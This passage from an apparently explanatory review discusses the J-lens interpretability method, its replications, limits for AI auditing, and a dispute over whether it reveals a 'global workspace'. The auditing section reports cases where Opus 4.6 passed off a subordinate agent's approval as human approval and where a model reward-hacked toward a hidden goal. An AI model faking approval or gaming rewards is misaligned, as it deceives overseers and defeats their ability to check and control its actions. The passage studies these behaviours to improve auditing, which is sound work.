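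*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports much poorer results from the template lens. Across five models, the template lens produced what the paper calls clean swaps in 1.4–9.8% of trials, compared with 15.7–59.0% for the paper's own method, which is based on the J-lens. The models and questions differed from Anthropic's, so how well the template lens works may depend heavily on the setting.

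Gurnee and colleagues report that the lists from the middle layers are usually interpretable, but some make no sense. They don't know whether these exceptions reflect noise, concepts without one-token names or content that people fail to recognise. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise, perhaps because the model has no content ready to output at that stage, or because the average Jacobian becomes a poor approximation over so many layers.

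A more serious limitation for auditors is that a list doesn't show how its words relate to each other. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the readout contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection". In another, Opus 4.6 had a subordinate agent approve an action and then passed this off as human approval, and the readout contained "fake" and "fraud". The words are almost the same, and only the transcript shows that the model had noticed someone else's deception in the first case and was committing its own in the second.

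This gap mattered when Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor J-lens lists for six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as an auditor using natural language autoencoders, a more resource-intensive readout that produces sentences. On a transcript about reward hacking, the auditor with J-lens lists scored 4.5 out of 10, while the one with autoencoders scored 10.0. The lists included "reward" and "rejection", but the auditor had to establish whether the model recognised that its answer had achieved a hidden goal. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to decide the right answers.

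### Replications, novelty and the workspace

The basic method works outside Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has computed lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* found the spider with Neuronpedia's lens for Gemma-3-4B, which averages across 616 passages. Readable lists alone don't show that a model uses these directions in its reasoning. The swaps in *MicroLens*, on another version of Gemma-3-4B, are better evidence because they changed an answer by changing the word it depended on. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, swaps using directions based on the J-lens also redirected answers in five models.

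It is less clear how well the readouts carry over between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that the lens vectors of language and vision models have approximately the same geometry once one set is rotated to match the other. Tuomi, using the logit lens, compared five networks that differed only in their random starting values. All five made the same distinction, but their top-ten lists for it had an average overlap of only 0.08. An auditor's list of warning words from one model therefore probably won't work unchanged on another.

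Much of the work also has precedents. *J-Space* notes that Anthropic researchers had already found two-hop reasoning and planned rhymes inside a model and changed them by intervening. Gurnee and colleagues credit earlier researchers with averaging Jacobians for particular relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, and with using the logit lens to find and alter the unspoken step in a two-hop question. The new parts are the averaged map from any state to the whole vocabulary and the tests of which tasks depend on it.

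The larger dispute is over what those tests show. Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory that says the brain makes a few selected contents available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities, describe their limits and propose further tests. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory's modern form, so their opinion carries weight. Their review isn't fully independent, though, because they wrote it during several rounds of discussion with one of the J-space paper's authors, while that paper was still changing partly in response to their questions.

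Some of the structural evidence for a workspace may result from how the lens selects its directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broadcasting. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the averaging favours directions that grow from layer to layer, so one would expect strong amplification even without a workspace. The experiment with mixtures of two countries is less open to this objection, because the researchers measured the sudden commitment to one country from the activations, without the lens. The commitment began at about the same depth where J-lens lists become readable.
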